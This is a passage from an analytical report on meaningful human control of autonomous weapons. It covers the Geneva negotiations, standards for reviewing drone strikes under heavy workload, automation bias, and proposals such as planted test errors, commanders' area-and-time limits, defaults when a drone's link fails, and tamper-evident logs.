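That is a good argument against using one number for every weapon, but not against having any numbers, because a government could set a minimum review time for attacks in cities and none for missile defence. Mako and Al-Thani themselves conclude that without stronger safeguards, such as minimum review procedures and stricter control for riskier functions, the flexible standard could become "more formal than substantive". They cite the reports of 20-second reviews in Gaza, which the Israeli military disputes, as a warning of how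 this might happen.

In March 2026, the US delegation in Geneva also rejected the word "control" itself, proposing "good faith human judgement and care" in place of "human control". The proposed wording describes the person's attitude. An operator with a jammed link could act in good faith and with great care and still be unable to stop the drone.

### The UN negotiating text

The talks in Geneva take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. A group of government experts has been meeting since 2017. In 2019 it adopted 11 guiding principles, one of which is that people can't transfer responsibility for using weapons to machines.

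From 2024, the experts worked on a draft known as the rolling text, which they revised after each round. Its central phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", combines "judgement", the word the United States prefers, with "control", the word many other states want. "Context-appropriate" lets the level of control vary between, say, a ship defending itself and a drone over a town. Several states want the requirement to cover a weapon's whole life, from design to use.

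The 2025 wording also called for measures to reduce automation bias among operators. This is one of the few times negotiators have addressed the possibility that a person who is present and has the authority to refuse will approve the machine's choice anyway. But the draft set no test of whether the measures worked. A state could cite a training course as compliance, although experiments on automation bias suggest that people can follow bad advice even after being warned that the machine makes mistakes.

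In September 2025, 42 states said in a joint statement that the draft was a good enough basis for negotiating an agreement. Support for a binding standard of human control had grown to more than 70 states by the March 2026 session, according to the Lieber Institute essay. On 22 October, 50 states, including Ireland, France, Germany and Brazil, proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft treaty by the end of that year. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting, adds that Russia, the United States and Israel opposed a timetable for binding rules and that Britain did not sign the proposal.

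### The Geneva decision of November 2026

The treaty's review conference ended on 21 November 2026. It asked countries "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument on autonomous weapons, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's reporting. The instrument may not be legally binding.

Most states wanted a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, but Russia blocked formal negotiations. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the talks will continue until 2028.

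The decision still means that countries now have to write an agreement, whereas before the conference experts had to recommend what one might contain. But the text needs consensus, so Russia or the United States can still block any wording on control that it dislikes. An agreed international standard therefore seems unlikely before 2028, although armies are already using the weapons it would cover.

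### Ten drones and sixty approvals an hour

Suppose one operator is responsible for ten armed drones, which crews replace as they are used up. Software selects the targets and sends the operator 60 an hour. Each strike needs the operator's approval, and the operator has 60 seconds to decide. The link to the drones is unreliable.

Sixty reviews of 60 seconds take up the entire hour. This load matches the ten-drone example in the queue models, in which requests arrived as fast as the operator could answer them. If the link is down for six minutes of the hour, the average review time available falls to 54 seconds per target. The operator also has to watch approved drones. If each flies for 67 seconds after approval, as in the earlier example of a truck two kilometres away, an average of slightly more than one drone is heading for a target at any moment. The operator is already studying the next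 target, so even when the link works, the power to abort is mostly nominal.

The approvals may or may not be nominal. One operator might study good live video for most of each minute and reject several targets an hour. Another might approve each target after three seconds and spend the rest of the minute trying to reconnect lost drones. Both follow the same procedure, so a useful standard has to distinguish between them.

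| Standard | What it requires here | Would it detect nominal approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Roff and Moyes | good information, time to judge and a chance to intervene for each attack | yes in principle, but it sets no measure |
| Horowitz and Scharre | an informed, conscious decision, with tested equipment and a trained operator | yes, if someone checks what the operator knew |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | strikes that stop when there is good reason to stop, and a person who understands the system | only if the poor reviews make the whole system unresponsive |
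| Red Cross | if the system counts as autonomous, limits on targets, area and time, and a working way to switch it off | perhaps not, because the approval may put it outside the rules |
| US directive | selection by a trained operator with a clear display | only if realistic tests include this workload |
| UN draft | judgement and control suited to the context, and steps against automation bias | it recognises the problem but sets no test |

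Roff and Moyes's standard is the strictest about losing the link, since an operator who can't reach a drone can't intervene in time. Horowitz and Scharre's standard could permit a lost link if the operator made a sound decision beforehand, as with a homing missile. An operator who decides in three seconds would fail both standards, but only if an investigator could establish how the operator reached each decision.

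The philosophers' tracking condition suggests a more practical test, which is to put a bus mislabeled as a truck into the queue and see whether the system still orders the strike. If it does, the system is failing to respond to an obvious reason to stop. But if the software removes the bus before the operator sees it, the system passes even though the operator contributed nothing. Tracking therefore measures whether the system as a whole works, and the condition can be met even when the operator's role is a formality.

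The American directive has a more awkward problem, which is that a three-second click could move a weapon into a category with less scrutiny. If the operator's approval counts as selecting the target, the ten drones are semi-autonomous and don't need senior review, whereas the same drones firing without approval would normally need it twice. The definition depends on how the designers intended the weapon to work, so they could honestly classify the drones as semi-autonomous and still be wrong about what happens at 60 targets an hour.

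The software that picks the targets may also fall outside the directive, which covers only weapon systems. Bondar and Mande of CSIS want the coming update to include any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it runs on a drone or on a server that commands drones. That would ensure the directive covers some targeting software, but not the software in this case, because their definition also excludes software that needs a person to approve the strike.

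A reviewer who applied any of these standards to the written procedure alone would not reliably identify an operator who spends three seconds on each approval. The reviewer would need records of the operator's behavior, or an audit that planted errors among the approvals.

### Whether "meaningful" is too vague

Arthur Holland Michel (2026) thinks the term "meaningful control" has done real damage. In *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Holland Michel points out that some people take it to mean a human hand on the trigger, while others think an engineer exercises it by writing targeting code years before the attack. States that agree on the phrase may therefore agree on very little about what it requires.

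He also finds it too passive, because an army can have an off switch, a chain of command and an accountable officer without anyone thinking about a particular strike. He proposes "mindful" human control, which requires the user to be present, conscious and undistracted, and to know when they are too tired or poorly informed to decide. A display could help by making the user check other sources for nearby civilians before approving an attack.

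Holland Michel's standard describes what is wrong with the three-second operator better than most of the official standards do. He says it is measurable but doesn't explain how to measure it, and an operator's state of mind is harder to inspect than an off switch. His claim that "it is impossible to rush a mindful act" also fits badly with air defence, where a trained crew may make a careful decision in a minute and may have less than two minutes before a missile hits.

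Defenders of "meaningful" can reply that law often relies on vague words, and that a treaty might never exist if it had to wait for a perfect definition. Courts have given content to "reasonable" over many years by applying it to particular cases. "Meaningful" can become clearer in the same way only if someone examines the cases and publishes the results. Military investigations are often secret or slow, as after the Minab strike, so the word could remain vague for decades.

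Replacing the word would not solve this. "Appropriate" is just as open to interpretation, and Holland Michel concedes that it may be too late to change the vocabulary. States could keep the current phrase and add requirements that an inspector can check, such as what information an operator must see or what a drone must do when its link fails.

### Control at each attack or across the weapon's life

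People also disagree about when humans must exercise control. Article 36 wanted human control in each attack. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* argues that this puts too much weight on the operator, who in some ways has the least control of anyone involved.

In this view, designers exercise control by choosing the data that trains the software and deciding what the display shows. Commanders exercise it by limiting a weapon to a certain area, time and type of target. Operators guide the weapon, watch it and can end an attack, but they may be overloaded, bored or too slow to keep up with the machine. The essay concludes that policies should accept the operator's limits and deal with foreseeable problems earlier.

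The accidents support this. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had a minute to decide, while others had spent years setting the software's broad criteria for identifying a missile. In the ten-drone case, the most important decision was probably the commander's choice to send one person 60 targets an hour, which a standard limited to the operator's clicks would not cover.

Earlier decisions can't entirely replace later ones, though, because they go out of date. Just Security's essay on the Pentagon's definitions describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a drone swarm against a formation of tanks spotted 20 minutes earlier. The commander's decision was sound when made, but the tanks have scattered for cover by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for individual tanks nearby, or who is responsible if they hit the wrong ones.

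Spreading control over many people also makes it easier to claim that control exists somewhere. The designer can say that the commander set the limits, the commander can say that the operator approved the strike, and the operator can say that the software chose the target. The lifecycle essay acknowledges this danger and calls on states to specify who exercises judgement, when and where. If they did, the two views would be compatible, because early limits would leave the operator less to decide and someone would still have to be able to stop an attack when the facts change.

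### Whether machines might follow the law better

The strongest objection to all these standards is that human control may make outcomes worse. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that robots might eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, partly because they don't act out of fear or anger. Software also doesn't tire, so it checks the sixtieth target of the hour as closely as the first, which few people could do.

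One reply to Arkin is that the law places its duties on people. Holland Michel writes that most people agree "only humans can enact compliance with the law". The American position also keeps responsibility with commanders and operators. But this doesn't fully answer Arkin, because a commander could fulfil a legal duty by choosing the more accurate machine, much as they might choose a guided bomb over an unguided one.

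How well software can replace human judgement depends on the kind of decision. Software may well become better than people at telling a tank from a tractor. But deciding whether destroying the tank is worth the expected harm to a family next door also requires knowing how much the tank matters to the battle that day, which images may not show. It may also be difficult for a drone to recognise that a soldier is trying to surrender. If ten drones run the same program, they may all make the same mistakes.

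The comparison also depends on how hurried the human operator is. Suppose 5% of the software's 60 targets an hour are wrong, and a hurried operator approves all the wrong ones. That leads to three wrong strikes an hour, as many as without the operator. If the operator also rejects a few correct targets, the system becomes less effective without becoming safer. Now suppose the operator reviews only 20 targets an hour, with three minutes for each, and catches half the errors. On average, one of the 20 is wrong, so there is one wrong strike every two hours. The share of strikes that hit the wrong target falls from 5% to about 2.6%, but the army also attacks only about a third as many targets.

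Whether that is a good trade depends on what the missed targets would have done. With incoming attack drones, as in the Octopus example, the case for letting software act is strong, and the American exemption for supervised defensive weapons reflects this. If the targets are lorries that the army can attack tomorrow, the slower pace does much less harm.

No public study compares how lawfully software and people choose targets in combat, so Arkin's argument remains a hypothesis. A commander who believes it should classify the ten drones as autonomous and submit them to the stricter review. Keeping an operator to approve 60 strikes an hour would avoid that review, but the operator would not have time to check the software's choices.

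## Proposals for keeping control under load, and the evidence for each

An army could give an operator with ten drones fewer targets to judge, test whether the operator catches errors, or have a commander make the main decisions before launch. Hardly anyone has tested these ideas on weapon operators. Most of the evidence comes from queueing models, hospitals, airports and psychology laboratories.

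### Limits on load

The Cipher Brief's article on Ukraine proposes capping the number of "priority" alerts one person can receive in a given period. Software would remove duplicates and sort the rest into tiers. This is meant to give the reviewer back time and attention. If a proper review takes one minute and a reviewer should be busy no more than 70% of the time, the cap is 42 alerts an hour. An army with 60 alerts an hour would then need a second reviewer or have to leave 18 unreviewed.

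If the weapons fire at those 18 anyway, the cap has only taken the person out of 18 decisions.

A cap on weapons per operator is easier to verify but controls workload less well. Ten drones over empty fields may need two decisions an hour, while four drones over a convoy may need 40.

Priority tiers change which requests wait longest, but they don't reduce the operator's work. In the earlier queue example with eight drones, the mean time to an answer was 5 minutes. If a quarter of the requests are urgent and the operator always takes those next, urgent requests get an answer in 2 minutes on average and the others in 6. The software's sorting therefore affects which targets a person sees in time. If the software refers only its low-confidence classifications to people, nobody reviews the mistakes it makes with high confidence.

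The evidence supports limiting operators' workload but doesn't establish a specific limit. The queue models predict late answers well before an operator is fully busy, and participants in the armed-drone simulation attacked more cancelled targets in busier sessions. But the prescribing experiment found no significant effect of workload on automation bias, and none of these studies tested a cap.

Commanders could instead add staff when workload rises, but they need a way to measure it during a mission. Questionnaires come too late, and at Fort Campbell the sensor estimates and the commanders' own accounts disagreed. Counting the requests that expire unanswered would be cruder but would need no sensors.

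Handing an overloaded operator's drones to a colleague can also cause problems. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, participants became less accurate after an increase of eight or more drones, so the colleague should probably receive the drones a few at a time. Handovers also require a spare operator, which many Ukrainian units don't have.

### Why a 99% approval rate is ambiguous

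The Cipher Brief's article also recommends regularly checking how often people overrule the software, and treating approval rates near 100% under heavy load as a warning. Such a rate is a sensible reason to start an inquiry, but it isn't enough to reach a conclusion. The table shows two invented cases with the same approval rate.

| | Excellent software, careful reviewer | Poor software, inattentive reviewer |
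|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong recommendations | 10 | 100 |
| Rejections | 10, all of them wrong targets | 10, more or less at random |
| Approval rate | 99% | 99% |
| Wrong targets approved | 0 | about 99 |
| Rejections if someone plants 20 known errors | about 20 | usually none |

Planted errors can distinguish the two reviewers because the tester knows the right answer. They can also be used to estimate how many real errors a reviewer missed. A reviewer who rejects 18 of 20 planted errors catches about 90%. If the same reviewer correctly rejected 10 real recommendations, there were probably about 11 real errors, one of which was missed. This estimate is rough because, with only 20 tests, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%.

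Logs of decision times help identify suspicious approvals, such as a two-second approval of a blurred image. A long decision time is weaker evidence of care, because the operator may have been looking at something else. If commanders judge operators by these logs, some operators will wait before clicking, or reject a few valid targets, to look attentive.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of the cases where reviewers agreed with the system, and requiring a written reason whether they agree or disagree. If only a rejection needs a reason, a busy reviewer can save time by approving. The book adds that overruling the system should not hurt a reviewer's career. Reviewers could still end up copying the same stock phrase as their written reason.

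### Planted errors in airport screening

Many airports already use planted test cases. Their software adds stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to images of real baggage and records whether the screener notices them. Under European Union rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum score have to retrain and pass a test before they can resume work.

*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of these test images on average. But when 51 of the screeners rated a sample, they judged that about a third had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. They found these problems in 65% of the images with loose items in a tray and 8% of those with bags. If screeners sometimes recognise a test, the 88%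 overstates how well they would detect a real weapon. Riz à Porta and colleagues still think the system serves its purpose, since most of the images looked realistic.

Planted cases may also make people reviewing strikes better at finding the software's mistakes, which are rare. People, including trained radiologists and airport screeners, miss more targets in a visual search when the targets are rare. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in 10% of the ordinary trials. Adding test trials with feedback raised the share of Ts that students found in the ordinary trials, and false alarms stayed rare.

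The benefit depended on how closely the test targets matched the real ones. When students searched for both Ts and Os, they improved most on the letter that appeared more often in the tests. Planting buses labelled as trucks might therefore help reviewers notice other buses but do little to help them notice ambulances. Finding letters is also far simpler than judging a strike.

A weapon system must also guarantee that approving a planted error never sends a real order to fire. Test cases can measure only whether reviewers catch errors that are visible on the screen. Reviewers who passed every test might still have approved the school in Minab as a target, because the outdated information gave them little reason to doubt it.

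### A five-second minimum

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* proposes that at least five seconds pass between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. The rule would exempt systems that shoot down incoming rockets and shells, and commanders could waive it when necessary.

The group bases the figure mainly on studies of drivers taking back control from self-driving cars. Drivers given less than about three seconds couldn't form even a minimal understanding of the situation, and extra time helped up to about seven seconds. The group concedes that the delay would be a disadvantage against an enemy whose weapons fire at machine speed.

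It also cites the British Tornado shot down by a Patriot battery, and says the operator had less than ten seconds to decide whether to fire. The British inquiry put the time at about one minute. If the inquiry is right, the crew had about 12 times the proposed minimum and still fired, because they had almost no evidence against the software's classification.

A rule requiring operators to wait five seconds before approving a target would prevent only the fastest approvals. An operator who now approves each target after three seconds could comply by waiting two more, and the disputed 20-second reviews in Gaza would have met the requirement. Forced waiting also has a poor record in search experiments. Becker and colleagues cite one in which people still missed rare targets more often despite a delay before they could answer.

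### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also recommends that people record their own judgement before they see the software's. This protects the information condition, because the operator has to look at the target without a label that may shape what they see.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The study didn't compare seeing the suggestion first with seeing it afterwards, so it is better evidence that suggestions can mislead experts than that delaying them would help.

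Having operators judge a target before they see the software's label isn't enough by itself. Holbrook's participants judged first and still usually switched to the robot's answer when it differed from theirs. A stronger version would send every disagreement to a second person. That takes time, so an army might hide the label on only one target in ten. Those cases would at least show how often its operators and software disagree.

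### Stating confidence

The Cipher Brief's article proposes that software give its reasons and a confidence score, so that reviewers can concentrate on doubtful cases. A score of 94% is useful only if about 94 of every 100 recommendations with that score turn out to be right. The score also gives the operator nothing to check. In an example from Americans for Responsible Innovation, a naval officer has time to read such a score but not to ask whether the radio signal behind it came from the ship in the picture. In earlier experiments on uncrewed vehicles, showing the automation's confidence didn't make people use it more accurately.

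An article on The Cove, an Australian Army discussion site, proposes a spoken check in which the operator reads out the recommendation, its confidence score, the model that produced it and the source of the data, and the commander acknowledges each item before authorising the strike. A second person would also have to approve any strike expected to cause more than a set level of civilian harm. Reading out the source might reveal that a target is based on a database entry nobody has updated for years. The article offers these measures as drafts for units to try and reports no results. A crew that recites the same four items 60 times an hour could easily stop listening.

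### Practising with failures

Crews can also practise with software that makes mistakes, which the Patriot crews never did. The Cipher Brief's article recommends including AI failures in war games, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training with cases known to be wrong.

The evidence for exposing operators to frequent automation failures in training is indirect. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment in which people detected more failures when automation was less reliable, though they still did worse than people working by hand. Frequent failures in training might create the same alertness, but it could fade after months with software that is nearly always right. West Point cadets resisted wrong advice better than the public did, though nobody has established that training was the reason.

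Rehearsing too many software failures could also teach crews to distrust the software when it is right, so exercises need to include cases where it is right but looks wrong.

### Setting limits by area and time

Michael Carey thinks the war in Ukraine has made it unworkable to rely on approving attacks one at a time. In his August 2026 essay for the Lieber Institute, he argues that an operator who approves machine-chosen targets in seconds is often only "laundering the machine's judgment through a human signature". He wants commanders to make the important decisions before launch, when they have time to think.

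Under his proposal, a commander first chooses what kinds of target a weapon may attack and how much it may do alone. Staff then divide the battlefield into cells and give each a risk level, a maximum level of autonomy and an expiry time. A drone certified to recognise tanks might attack them without approval in an empty cell between noon and two o'clock. In a cell with a hospital, it would need a higher certification or direct human control. When the expiry time passes, the drone drops to its most restrictive mode.

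The drone carries the map, so it can stay within these limits without a link. Each limit also has a named author and a time, which gives investigators a specific record to examine.

Carey cites the Aegis warship, with its prepared modes, as a precedent, but admits that the comparison is incomplete. A warship is slow and mostly defensive, while a drone may fly over a village, a friendly platoon and empty enemy ground in a single flight. He therefore adds the map. Armies already use no-fire areas and "kill boxes" that open and close at set times. These precedents are good evidence that commanders can work this way, but much weaker evidence that civilians would be safe.

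The most obvious objection is that civilians move. A car at 50 kilometres an hour crosses a two-kilometre cell in less than two and a half minutes, so a cell that was empty at noon may contain civilians five minutes later. Smaller cells and shorter windows would help, but they mean more work for the staff. If the staff cover an area 25 kilometres deep and 20 wide, and each cell needs a one-minute review every six hours, two-kilometre cells require about two hours of work in each six-hour period. Half-kilometre cells require more than 33 hours, which would take six people working without a break.

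Carey expects AI to become better than people at classifying cells and would welcome machine-drafted maps. A tired officer could then approve 2,000 cells without checking them properly, which would move the original problem from the drone operator to the headquarters. He says that people must still make the decisions about cells, and that staff can make the cells large enough to review. But larger cells are more likely to contain both soldiers and civilians.

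Certification could also be weak, and Carey concedes that it will never be perfect. In 2019, seven years after the first American directive, a Pentagon spokesperson quoted by Human Rights Watch said that no weapon had yet needed the directive's senior review. The Arms Control Association reports that this year's Pentagon budget request cut funding by two-thirds for the office that would oversee realistic testing under the Senate's draft defence bill.

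Michael Santoro makes a related case in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He imagines soldiers who know only that a threat involves a white van. He thinks doctrine should settle beforehand how many harmless vans it is acceptable to attack to stop a dangerous one, rather than leaving a stressed operator to decide. He also argues that if the cues a person relies on are systematic, a model can learn them too.

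That argument is weaker when the operator knows something the software doesn't, for example if they have just heard on the radio that an aid convoy is using white vans. Santoro would still have operators watch for signs that the whole system is going wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) similarly separates people who handle individual cases from people who look for patterns and can switch the software off. But a pattern becomes visible only after several decisions, and with weapons, some of those may already have killed the wrong people.

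### Defaults when the link fails

Someone also has to decide beforehand what a drone does when it loses contact. A fibre-optic cable prevents loss of contact as long as the cable stays intact. The table compares three defaults for a radio-controlled attack drone.

| Default | Effect on human control | Military cost | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abort | no attack goes ahead that a person can't stop | jamming alone can defeat the attack | the drone comes down somewhere with its explosive |
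| Return | the same, and the operator may regain contact | the drone has to save power for the trip back, which can halve its reach | it may have no safe way to land, or may lead the enemy to its crew |
| Continue | the person's choice of target stands, but nobody can revise it | lowest, since jamming doesn't stop the attack | the drone hits a bus that has pulled up beside the truck |

If jamming cuts the link in 60% of attacks, an army whose drones always abort when the link is lost needs two and a half times as many drones to complete the same number of strikes. This explains why armies facing heavy jamming favour the last default. The Department of Defense directive allows some risk of unintended attacks. It defines minimising failure as reducing such attacks to "acceptable levels" while still completing missions, and says this doesn't mean never attacking.

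A commander could set the default by area and by the time left before impact, using a map like Carey's. Continuing is easier to defend when a drone is five seconds from a truck on an empty front-line road than when it is a minute from a truck in a town. If the operator hasn't yet chosen a target, continuing would mean letting the software choose one, which delegates a different and much larger decision.

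The Senate's draft would require fail-safe mechanisms that let people take manual control. These would help an operator when the software malfunctions, but not when the link is down. None of the public accounts from Ukraine compares the results of different defaults, so nobody outside the armed forces can say how many mistaken strikes an abort rule would prevent or how many other attacks it would stop.

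### What tamper-evident records can establish

Most of these proposals depend on records that nobody has altered. A common way to protect a log is to give each entry a code calculated from its contents and the entry before it. If someone changes an entry, the codes no longer match.

In his essay for the Lieber Institute, Burak Oktenli lists what a good record can establish about a drone swarm. It can show whether the sensors agreed, what probability the software assigned to its conclusion, what drove that conclusion, when each step happened, and whether the software's conclusion changed along the way. A log could also show that the word "truck" appeared at 14:02:10, that the operator approved the strike three seconds later, and that the link failed at 14:02:30. Investigators could then rule out a claim that the operator had studied the target for a minute.

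The log can't establish that the object was a truck, because a protected record proves only that nobody changed the data after the system stored it. Oktenli warns that an enemy could slowly distort what a swarm's sensors pick up over several weeks. Every entry would agree with the others, and the probabilities would look normal. He therefore treats checking the inputs as a separate duty from protecting the log.

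Records also have gaps. A drone that attacks without a link to its operator may destroy its only log in the explosion, and no log shows what the operator was thinking.

The Senate's draft would require autonomous weapons to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. It would also create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The near-miss reports would be especially valuable because accident investigations usually leave near misses out. On 22 October 2026, the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to include strong safeguards in the final bill.

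For the Minab strike, a protected log could show which database entry the planners used, which warnings appeared and who bypassed them. It would also preserve the entry that listed the school as a military site, but investigators would need outside evidence, such as a recent satellite image, to establish that the entry was wrong.
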